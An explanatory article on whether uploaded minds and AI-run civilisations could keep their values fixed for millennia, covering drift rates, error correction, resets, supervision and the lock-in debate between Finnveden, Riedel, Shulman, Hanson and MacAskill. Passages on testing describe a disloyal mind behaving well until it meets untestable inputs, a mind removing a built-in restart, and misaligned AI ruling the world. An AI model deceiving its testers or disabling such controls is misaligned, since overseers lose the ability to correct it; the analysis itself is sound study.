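# Whether uploaded minds and AI-run civilisations would stay predictable over thousands of years

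## What staying predictable means for a mind or a civilisation

A person or society is predictable over the long run if someone could foretell what they will want and do after thousands of years of learning, travel and change. Ordinary lives are too short for this question to arise, but two proposed technologies, neither yet built, would raise it. Mind uploading would run a human mind as software, so a person could in principle continue for as long as someone maintained the hardware. Sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could run a society's government, defence and economy, so the society would no longer depend on each human generation passing its goals to the next.

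A crew of uploaded people might leave for a star 1,000 light years away at 99% of the speed of light, with instructions from their home government to settle the system, keep the peace with anyone who comes later, and report back. The ship would arrive 1,010 years later by the calendar at home. The crew's first message from the star would take another 1,000 years to return, so nobody at home would learn how things turned out until about 2,010 years after departure. Until then, people at home would have to assume something about what the crew will want on arrival, if only to decide whether a second ship should expect a friendly reception.

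Physicists have seriously proposed such voyages. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel, quotes a paper that Frank Tipler gave at a NASA workshop in 1997. Tipler calculated that a 100-gram payload storing one bit per atom could hold about 10,000 human-equivalent personalities at 10^20 bits each. He predicted that no flesh-and-blood human would ever cross interstellar space.

### Uploads and AI-run civilisations

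An upload is a human mind run as software from a detailed scan of a brain. Neuroscientists call this a brain emulation, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". The philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes several routes in *Mind Uploading*. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, and load the neurons and their connections into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain alive, so the upload would have a biological twin.

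If the copying is perfect, the result is what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph, a system whose parts respond to every input just as the corresponding parts of the brain would. Most of his essay concerns whether such a system would be conscious (he thinks so) and whether it would be the same person (he is unsure). A forecaster can leave both questions open, because a functional isomorph behaves as the original would have either way, but does need his assumption that a computer can reproduce what neurons do. The match also holds only at the moment of copying. A crew member and the twin she leaves at home share every memory up to the scan and none after it, so the home government can learn much less from the twin about the woman who arrives than about the woman who left.

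*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that matters for prediction. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about an unrecorded childhood memory, it will most likely make one up. It will also probably fail in situations the diary does not cover, and a thousand-year voyage consists largely of situations that no record covers.

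Emulation removes that difficulty, but a faithful copy of a person would still change with experience. Brains rewire themselves as they learn, and at the full-emulation end of the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, the model grows and prunes connections as a living brain does. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, defining an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales and that may also modify itself.

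No group has yet met this standard for any animal. Biologists have long had the complete wiring diagram of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, but they still cannot emulate its brain activity. In the McGovern Institute's collection of views, *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest map so far by number of neurons. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach". In human tissue, the largest volume that Zanichelli and colleagues found mapped down to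 single synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Recording lags behind mapping, and no team has captured more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once, cell by cell.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that found food, stopped to groom itself and ate, and viral posts called it an uploaded fly. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), says that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the team chose by hand how signals from the brain model steer the body. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, so even random signals could have produced what looked like fly behaviour. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that a wiring map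 gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Anyone who tests an upload before a long voyage will face the same problem on a larger scale, because good conduct in a simple test environment may be due more to the environment than to the mind.

Estimates of how far off uploading is vary considerably. The McGovern Institute's article puts a complete map of a mouse brain 10 to 15 years away. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a co-author of the 2025 report, describes a path to one in about five years for $100 million, and calls it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. No one has yet observed an upload's behaviour, so claims about what uploads will want after a thousand years rest on theory and on analogies with people, institutions and existing AI systems.

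An AI-run civilisation is a society in which AI systems run the government, defence and economy. It may have human or uploaded citizens, or none. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) assume an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They observe that a ruler or founder today can delegate only to people, who always have other desires. An institution with AGI could instead give artificial minds every task that its survival requires.

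Forecasters face different uncertainties about uploads and AI systems. An upload starts with the values of a human being, whom others may have known for decades, while an AI system starts with whatever goals its makers managed to give it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling those goals, which researchers call the alignment problem.

### Actions, goals, stability and trust

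Someone who asks whether the crew will stay "predictable" may be asking whether others can predict its individual actions, whether they can predict its goals, whether its values will stay the same, or whether it deserves trust. One of these can easily be true without the others.

A spectator watching a chess master play a beginner cannot foresee the master's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as he does. But she can foresee that he will win, because she knows his goal and his skill, and many sequences of moves lead to a win. Similarly, people at home might have no idea where the crew will build or what machines it will use, and still expect it to secure energy and raw materials if it wants to settle. Prediction is somewhat easier in chess, because the master has one goal and the rules define what counts as reaching it. A crew with several conflicting goals, and with options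 that nobody at home has imagined, is harder to predict even for a forecaster who knows all its goals.

Goals can be predictable even if they change. If some pressure moves every society towards the same goals, an observer who understands that pressure can predict them without considering what the founders intended. Fixed goals do not guarantee a good forecast either, because an actor may hold the same values for ten thousand years without outsiders ever learning what they are.

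Stability is a property of the actor, regardless of what observers know. Value drift is a change in what an agent or society ultimately wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed. A crew that learns better ways to grow food has not drifted. Neither has a crew that changes its mind about a principle for reasons its founders would have accepted, though that change may upset a forecast as badly as drift would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of lasting for a very long time, as judged by a hyper-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course. People with less information can say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable" because they are unsure which kind of institution they have, even though the institution itself may be almost certain to last or almost certain to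 fail.

A crew can be predictable without being trustworthy. One that is certain to attack every later ship is as predictable as one that is certain to welcome it. To trust the crew, others need reason to think that its goals leave room for their interests and that it will keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. Unchanged values may still not be enough, because circumstances change. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an uploaded human as made very powerful by fast, self-modified thought but disconnected from humanity. A person's good behaviour among equals does not show how she would behave in that position.

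### Subjective time

Subjective time is time as a mind lives it. It can differ from calendar time for two reasons, and both apply to the crew.

One is relativity. Measured from home, clocks on a ship travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light run slow by the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²), which is about 7.1 at *v* = 0.99. At that speed, the 1,010-year voyage takes about 142 years aboard, which is still long by human standards.

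The other reason is the speed of the computer. Over 1,000 calendar years, an upload run 1,000 times faster than a biological brain experiences a million years, and one run 1,000 times slower experiences one year. Tipler noticed that a slow computer gives a crew the benefit of relativistic time dilation without flying as fast. The two effects multiply. If the crew travelling at 99% of light speed were also run 1,000 times slower, it would experience the whole crossing as about 52 days. If it were run 1,000 times faster, it would experience about 142,000 years before reaching the star.

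Commercial interest so far is in uploads that run fast. In the announcement of its virtual fly, Eon Systems (2026) described a successful human upload as editable, able to run faster than real time, and aligned with the person's values and memories. That alignment is in tension with the other two properties, since a faster mind experiences more years in which it can change, and editing can change it directly.

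### The drift rate

A single number makes claims about stability easier to compare. The drift rate, *h*, is the chance per year that an actor's values change enough to break a given prediction about it. If *h* stays the same every year, the chance that the prediction survives one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it survives *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. For small *h* this is very nearly

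exp(−*hT*).

For a 50% chance of unchanged values after 1,000 years, *hT* must equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so the drift rate *h* must be about 0.07% a year. A 90% chance requires a rate of about 0.01% a year. At 1% a year, which would be remarkably steady for a friend, the chance of unchanged values after 1,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

The years in *T* have to come from the right clock. If experience and reflection cause the drift, subjective years count. Faults in the hardware accumulate with the ship's own physical time, however slowly the minds aboard are running, and upheavals in the home government follow the calendar at home. Assume that drift comes from experience alone, at 0.07% per subjective year:

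| Mind | Subjective years lived | Chance of unchanged values |
|---|---|---|
| At home for 1,000 years, run 1,000 times slower | 1 | 99.9% |
| Crew at 99% of light speed, run at human speed | 142 | 91% |
| At home for 1,000 years, run at human speed | 1,000 | 50% |
| At home for 1,000 years, run 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 | practically nil |

This simple formula can mislead. The drift rate *h* depends on the prediction as much as on the actor. "The crew will still want to go on living" should have a far lower drift rate than "the crew will still accept orders from home", and a low rate for the first is no evidence about the second. The rate may also vary over time. A colony could pass through a turbulent century and then settle down, in which case the sum of the yearly rates replaces the product *hT*. Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for an event after which some important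 feature of that future is far less uncertain than before. In the formula, the drift rate for that feature falls close to zero and stays there.

If the home government is unsure of *h*, it should average the chances of survival under each possible drift rate, not the drift rates themselves. Suppose it thinks the crew's drift rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is practically zero at the first rate and 99% at the second, so the overall chance is just under 50%. Putting the average rate of about 0.5% into the formula would wrongly give a chance below 1%. Uncertainty about *h* therefore leaves a real possibility of very long stability even when the average drift rate seems to rule it out. Most of the dispute about uploads and AI-run civilisations reflects this kind of uncertainty, since nobody has measured *h* for either.

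### Five claims about the far future

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish five main positions on what happens to values in the long run, each with a different consequence for the people waiting at home.

- Extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years. A thousand-year voyage could easily fall before the end, so the claim on its own leaves the crew's wants on arrival open.
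- Darwinian convergence: intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness. Forecasters could then largely ignore the crew's instructions and ask which descendants would multiply fastest.
- Convergence through reflection: moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. The crew's goals would be predictable to anyone who knew where reflection leads.
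- Lasting unpredictability: at no point will it be possible to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following 1,000 years. That is almost exactly the length of the voyage, and if the claim is right the home government's question has no answer.
- Contingent stability: societies can stabilise many of their features for millions or even trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so the outcome depends on what happens early on. An observer would then study the founding of the colony, and any later moment at which its values became fixed.

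Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend contingent stability, and they think lasting unpredictability is unlikely. They also grant that someone could reasonably argue for extinction or either kind of convergence as the probable outcome. This is consistent with their own claim, which is mainly about feasibility. They argue that AGI would make it possible to keep a wide variety of values stable, by means such as error-corrected storage and resets to a tested state, but they say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

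## The case that values can be kept fixed for millions of years

Founders of states and religions have rarely kept control of what they founded. They died, their successors wanted other things, and their instructions did not cover later events. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would let founders overcome all of these problems if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself.

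To keep an institution's values fixed for millions of years, its founders would have to store their values in a form that can answer questions, keep the stored data intact, build agents that share the values, stop those agents from changing, and prevent outsiders from interfering. A failure at any of these points could end the institution or turn it to other purposes.

### Storing values as minds

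Written instructions eventually have to be applied to a case that their authors never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the Bible as an example. Nobody can ask its authors about later technologies, and they recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have said. A crew carrying a written charter from its home government would have the same problem the first time it found something at the star that the drafters had not imagined.

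Alternatively, the founders could store a mind. If uploading works, they could leave scans of themselves for later generations to run and consult. If it does not, an AGI could spend a long time going through edge cases with the founders until it could predict how they would judge new ones. Either kind of mind could hold a specific goal, such as banning certain weapons, or an open-ended one, such as doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The method does not suit every set of values. For example, founders who object to lock-in itself would violate their values by locking them in.

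A stored person also gives less definite answers than a written rule. The same person might answer a hard question differently depending on which side she heard first, so a perfect copy of her does not guarantee a single answer.

### Protecting the data

Error correction means storing or computing something redundantly, so that a machine can find and repair random faults. Suppose, for example, that a stored mind takes up 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. In any year, each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. Once a year a machine compares the copies and sets every bit to the value that most of them hold.

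With three copies, a bit goes permanently wrong only if at least two copies of it flip in the same year. The vote then overwrites any remaining correct copy with the error, so later checks cannot detect it. The chance of this is about 3 × (10^-6)², or 3 × 10^-12 per bit per year, which gives about 3,000 wrong bits a year in a file of 10^15 bits. With nine copies, at least five must flip in the same year. Five copies can be chosen from nine in 126 ways, so the chance is about 126 × (10^-6)^5, or 1.3 × 10^-28 per bit per year. Over a billion years, the chance of even one wrong bit in the whole file is about 1 in 8,000.

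| Copies | Expected wrong bits per year | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | the file is noise |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 trillion (0.3% of the file) |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 million |
| 7 | 0.000000035 | 35 |
| 9 | about 10^-13 | 0.00013 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 300,000, so even a much larger file needs few extra copies. For a mind of 10^20 bits, the figure Tipler used, eleven copies would protect slightly better than nine do here.

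These assumptions are pessimistic about hardware. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden did a similar calculation for one petabyte, assuming daily repairs and a published failure rate for ordinary computer memory. Five copies of each bit gave about a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte would survive a billion years without an error. He then multiplied the storage by five again, to 25 times the original, to protect against an earthquake or a careless deletion at one site. His calculation assumes that a working civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. An unmaintained disk would eventually lose its magnetism, and error correction could not recover the data.

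Faults can also build up during the long computations needed to run a mind. To prevent this, each part of a computation can be performed several times on separate hardware and the most common result passed on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite results going back to John von Neumann in 1952, which show that the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

These figures assume that faults strike the copies independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of something that ruins every copy at once, such as a war or a flaw in the program that counts the votes. That risk is about eight million times the yearly risk of a wrong bit with nine copies, and adding more copies would not reduce it. The chance of such an event within 1,000 years is 0.1%, which a home government could probably accept. Within a million years the chance is 63%,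 and within a billion years the event is practically certain.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that only small hardware faults can fairly be assumed to be independent. For larger accidents, they propose keeping copies far apart, across the Earth and eventually across space, and replacing each one as soon as something happens to it. Distance protects well against earthquakes and meteors, but not against a fault in software that every site runs or against someone with access to all the sites. By this calculation, random decay is a negligible threat to stored values, which leaves shared flaws and deliberate action as the main threats.

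### Aligning the agents

Intact data is of little use if the agents running the institution don't share its goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an AGI aligned with an institution's goal if it is at least as good at furthering that goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human, and if it only harms the goal by accident. The second condition matters especially for stability. Redundancy protects well against accidents, but a capable agent that wanted to destroy the institution would look for a weakness that all the backups share.

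"AGI and Lock-In" suggests that people could probably solve the alignment problem with enough time and effort, partly because lock-in requires only an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a mind much cleverer than its makers. An institution that could ban rival AI systems could also use slow and costly safety methods, since its own systems would not have to compete. A close match to the founders' values might also be enough. Human institutions pass on values imperfectly in every generation, so a founder might prefer to pass them on imperfectly once, to an AGI that never needs a successor.

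An uploaded copy of a founder starts with the founder's goals in full detail, but many human goals refer to the person who holds them. Two copies of the same woman may each want their own happiness and come into conflict over it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that some of the drift in human values is avoidable, and expect that designers could control the goals of a newly built mind better than those of an upload. Their case for stability is therefore stronger for an AI-run civilisation than for a group of uploaded people, unless someone edits the uploads or supervises them closely.

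They think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary human politics is to continue. They leave open whether the institutions of such a world would be stable.

### Stopping drift

An aligned agent still has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change what it wants. If an AGI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction alone would preserve them. Human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that an AGI's values may be too. They propose several methods by which an institution could keep pursuing its original goals even if its members' goals sometimes drifted.

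For a difficult or high-stakes decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it for a ruling. The copy would never have run before, so its values would have had no chance to drift, but it would also know nothing about events since the founding. After 10,000 years it might need a long briefing to understand the dispute, and whoever wrote the briefing would have considerable influence over the ruling. A long enough briefing could also change the copy's values before it ruled.

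The institution could reduce this influence by waking many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all could then compare conclusions. If they agreed, the order of presentation probably did not decide the result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this method to remove much of the arbitrariness but perhaps not all of it. It uses more computing and delays the decision, and if the copies still disagree after discussion, the institution has no authentic answer to follow.

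Majority votes deal with drift that is effectively random. If each of nine judges has an independent 5% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 1 in 30,000. As with the stored data, this result depends on independence, which is much harder to justify assuming for minds than for disks. Nine copies of one original share its blind spots, so an argument that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest.

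A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* gave an example of how a locked-in goal could still fail. A civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems twice as efficient. The argument relies on a reasoning flaw that all the civilisation's minds share, and the new design actually produces something else. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch every such argument. A reply broadly agreed that a civilisation which keeps thinking about its values cannot be sure its thinking is sound, and maintained only that it could remove the other sources of instability. This is a substantial concession, since most civilisations that anyone would want to live in would keep thinking about their values.

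For routine work, the institution could regularly reset a digital mind to an earlier state that has been saved and tested. If a mind has a 1% chance of drifting in each subjective year and the institution resets every copy yearly, at most about 1% of the copies will have drifted at any time. None can stay that way for longer than a year, provided that they cannot interfere with the reset. But each reset erases a year's memories and skills, so resets suit a guard or a clerk better than a scientist, whose work may depend on years of accumulated thought.

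Scientists and engineers would need supervisors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe researchers who think about a subject for a long time while copies of them that have spent far less time on it approve each new insight or design. These supervisors could not judge the merit of every action, but they could block a catastrophic one, particularly if they had tools for reading the researchers' thoughts. The system would probably be slow, and the supervisors would have to reject some good ideas because they could not understand them.

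Both resets and supervision rely on tests, in which the institution simulates important situations and watches how a mind behaves. Years of experience may take too many resources to simulate. A voyage lasting 142 years by the crew's own clock, for example, would be too long to rehearse. There are also mathematical inputs that a mind could easily recognise but that testers would find practically impossible to generate. A disloyal mind could behave well until it met one of these untested situations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose extra supervision whenever something untestable comes up, and methods for inspecting a mind's goals directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote large resources to the problem could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

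The most drastic method is to ban dangerous inquiry. If some line of thought repeatedly made copies disagree or doubt the founding principles, the institution could train simple AI systems to recognise it and keep everyone away from it. It could go further and stop philosophy, then technology, then social change of any kind. Even an incoherent set of values might survive this way, because nobody would examine it. But the institution would stagnate, which could be fatal on the longest timescales if it stopped developing technology before it could leave the Earth. The commenter doubted that an institution could ban philosophy and keep technology, since people often have to settle philosophical questions before using a new technology safely.

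Many of these methods would be cruel if the minds are conscious. Resetting an upload to last year's state erases a year of someone's life. A judge woken for one case and then shut down might live for only an afternoon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman illustrate how well testers could come to know a mind by imagining thousands of conversations with copies of one person, some of them under stress or on drugs. The tests would also include direct changes to the simulated brain chemistry and years spent in artificial surroundings. Founders who cared about the welfare of digital people would have to violate that value to preserve it this way. Uploads who knew what was planned for them would also have good reason to resist, which would create the kind of conflict the methods are supposed to remove.

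Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts the argument about error correction and sees it as a warning. It proposes building limits into powerful digital minds, such as random noise in their parameters, a fixed lifespan, or compulsory restarts that interrupt their hold on power. It acknowledges that noise would probably make a mind worse at everything, including useful work, and that a mind able to modify its own design could remove a built-in restart. Restarts could therefore preserve a regime or end it, depending on who controls them.

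### Preventing disruption

For the last step, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic superiority, can produce any number of loyal AGI agents, and tries to stay in power for as long as possible.

Natural events pose little threat to such an institution. Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe for humanity this century, or roughly one in a million a year. The authors expect an AI civilisation to be considerably safer than that. Large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly because dust could block sunlight for years and kill the plants people eat, whereas machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. The ageing Sun will probably end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, which leaves ample time to reach other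 stars.

Human opponents would also have little chance. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside, and aligned AGI would do neither. The institution could assign one AGI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 a set of eight advanced AI chips rented for about $10 an hour and probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. They do not think the institution would have to watch everyone this closely. It would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space that it does not control. Its own expeditions would also be dangerous if the crews' values were not stable, because a crew beyond its reach could found a competitor.

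In the paper, the main worry about human opponents is cybersecurity. A single attack might do more damage to a world that depends on one institution than to a world where power is spread out. Alien civilisations could also be as strong as the institution or stronger, but first contact is probably billions of years away, according to the models the paper cites.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain about aligning AGI and keeping it aligned. They know of no credible objection that rules out complete stability, but they have no argument that identifies and excludes every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

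Their confidence also depends on the timescale. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stand still. To last a trillion years, it would have to travel through space and survive physical events that nobody yet understands. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable that long, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

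Like the rest of their case, these probabilities concern only what is feasible for an institution that is already determined and dominant. A home government would be misreading the 20% if it took it as the chance that its own crew would stay loyal. That chance could be far lower for a crew that nobody has tested or supervises, and far higher for a short voyage with most of the crew in storage.

### Societies that reset themselves

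Parts of *AGI and Lock-in* began as an unfinished report by the physicist Jess Riedel at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), Riedel had already examined whether AGI could fix its goals permanently. The writer Holden Karnofsky drew on those notes for the idea that a society could keep several copies of everything important and use them to undo any change.

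*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) gives a concrete version. Whoever sets up a virtual world for digital people could program it to detect particular changes, such as a new ruler or a different dominant religion. If one occurred, the software would return the whole community, including the people, to an earlier state, and the inhabitants would not remember the change. An outsider who knew which changes triggered a reset could predict the community's religion or ruler for as long as the computers ran, without knowing anything about its members.

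Hanson (2021), in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, replied that Karnofsky had left out the cost. In the competitive world he expects, uploads do nearly all the work, including building and maintaining the computers they run on, and most must work most of the time just to pay for their own existence. A society that restored its workers from copies made generations ago would have a workforce trained for machines and organisations that no longer existed. Hanson called this "crazy expensive" and expected such societies to lose to others that let their workers keep up. He wrote that he does worry about two exceptions, a world government with no outside competitors and places that are much cheaper to defend than to attack.

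In the discussion below Hanson's post, Karnofsky described the full reset as an extreme case meant to aid intuition. A regime could instead reset people's minds but keep selected information, such as research results, and so lose less competitiveness. How much less is hard to say, because skilled work also depends on habits and working relationships, which a reset would destroy. Resetting only the rulers and police would reduce competitiveness less than resetting everyone, and it could be enough because a constitution can survive many changes in how people do their jobs.

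In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky called his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in his thinking about it. He still believed that technology could remove many of the causes of past change. It could end death and the turnover of generations, let governments see and control much more, and protect societies from natural shocks. Competition between societies was the exception, because rival governments could attack each other however advanced they were. He suggested that even this competition might end if the first developer of powerful AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack.

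In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden likewise agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. But he also gave a non-trivial probability to one institution becoming dominant, and to rivals either founding a shared one or each becoming stable behind strong defences. He said he believes this largely because the scenarios sound plausible and he has heard no great argument for a particular alternative. Without a dominant power, the argument for lock-in depends on military and political conditions that nobody can yet estimate well.

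The resources needed to keep values fixed would matter even to a dominant institution. One commenter asked whether storing everything 25 times over would weaken a civilisation against its rivals, or tempt it to accept some drift in return for more capacity. Finnveden answered that this could take few resources if the institution protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. That seems right, but storage was always the least demanding part of the plan. Resets, supervision and bans on inquiry could be a far greater burden, because they affect what a civilisation can learn.

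### Whether anyone would choose lock-in

Even if stability is possible, people would have to want it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that lock-in becomes more likely the longer a society lasts. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000. A free society might push the yearly chance towards zero and keep it there, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a society which had permanently made lock-in very unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself. The reply is fair, but knowing that a society will always avoid lock-in would give a forecaster very little idea of what it will want.

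In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events within the lifetimes of people now alive are fairly likely, and not merely able, to have predictable effects on the very distant future. His first mechanism builds on *AGI and Lock-in*. A dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AGI to understand and enforce it, and stores copies of that AGI in many places. As the AGI systems in daily use learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would enforce it.

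Immortality is another of his mechanisms. He imagines that Stalin had uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Long life alone might achieve much less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. The copies would make more difference, because coups need accomplices and the people best placed to help would be copies of Stalin. But the regime would still depend on the copies staying loyal to one another after years in different jobs, even though each would have Stalin's appetite for power.

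A regime could also design its future citizens to approve of it, and would then have little need to watch them. Or people could fix their own values. MacAskill expects that digital people will one day be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot might make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind, and others might do the same under social pressure. Some edits would leave a person with no reason to reverse them, such as choosing to obey a particular teacher and to want to go on obeying him. Knowing about such an edit could help someone predict an upload better than centuries of observation would, but only if the upload disclosed the edit truthfully and it worked as intended.

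A government could start with temporary control and extend it in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", it secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which cover more than 10,000 years, and about a 12% chance of completing twenty, which cover about 10 million years. If it instead faced a 10% risk of losing power every decade, it would almost certainly be gone within a few centuries. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that each success halves the yearly risk. That is plausible while a regime is still developing its methods of control, but harder to believe once it has used up the easy improvements.

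MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is his personal judgement about how good the future will be, and he could hold it while being very uncertain about what any particular society will do.

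## The case that digital minds will drift and their institutions decay

MacAskill made an earlier version of his argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), relying partly on the fact that AGI software need not age. Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, posted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the day the book came out. He accepted that software can be immortal but denied that immortality would keep its values fixed.

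### Immortality without fixed values

Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He also argues that immortality does not bring power. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete with one another all the time. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument needs a power whose values stay stable for some reason other than immortality, and which then takes over the world. The only route to this he found in the book was "foom", in which one AI improves itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

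These examples show that an unlimited lifespan is not enough to keep an institution stable. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also rely on stored minds, majority votes and resets, which no firm or nation has had. A company cannot wake its founder as he was at the start and ask whether he approves of what it has become, so its history is weak evidence about an institution that could do this. Software is a better test because programmers have always been able to keep clean copies of it, yet Hanson says it "consistently rots".

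### How software rots

Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, which accompanies an interview with Hanson, attributes software rot to interdependencies in the code. It contrasts code with a house eaten by termites, since the stored bits do not decay. A programmer who needs a new feature quickly will usually build it on existing parts. Other programmers then build on that feature, and anyone who later changes one part has to check everything that relies on it.

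A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could affect each other. If its designers divide it into 100 modules of ten parts, and the modules interact only through fixed connections, there are 4,500 pairs of parts within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules. That makes 9,450 pairs in total, about 2% as many. Keeping to such a design takes discipline, because bypassing the fixed connections saves time in the short run. A reader of Overcoming Bias, describing how software rots, wrote that people who start a program think about the whole, while those who maintain it give priority to the next bug or feature.

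In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson divides a system into content, which people can add or change without altering the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Eventually a new problem calls for a different architecture, and starting again takes less work than adapting the old one. Lawson (2022), in *The collapse of complex software*, notes that this resembles Joseph Tainter's theory of why societies collapse. In Tainter's account, people keep adding layers of complexity because that worked in the past, even when new layers no longer help, until they abolish the old system and start from scratch.

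Hanson extends the idea beyond software. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson observes that owners can keep a car or a building going indefinitely by replacing worn parts, but complex systems that adapt to their surroundings rarely have replaceable parts. Hanson counts brains, firms, empires, legal systems and machine learning systems among those that become less adaptable with age. Such a system's chance of failure rises every year, whereas a system that does not decay can face the same chance every year. An actor with a constant drift rate of 0.01% a year has a 90% chance of unchanged values after 1,000 years. If the rate starts at 0.01% but doubles every century, the chance is about 1 in 2.6 million.

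The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputes the pattern. In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), he says that software usually fails because people stop maintaining it, and he thinks that well-maintained software becomes more flexible. Linux, for example, began as a way to run Unix on one kind of personal computer, and now runs much of the Internet and forms the basis of Android. Hanson answered that such programs last because their core architecture suits a stable problem. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can say the same of any old program that still works well. There is also little history to go on. Regehr, in *When Software Ages Badly*, points out that people have been writing software for hardly more than half a century, and suspects that most existing code dates from after 2000.

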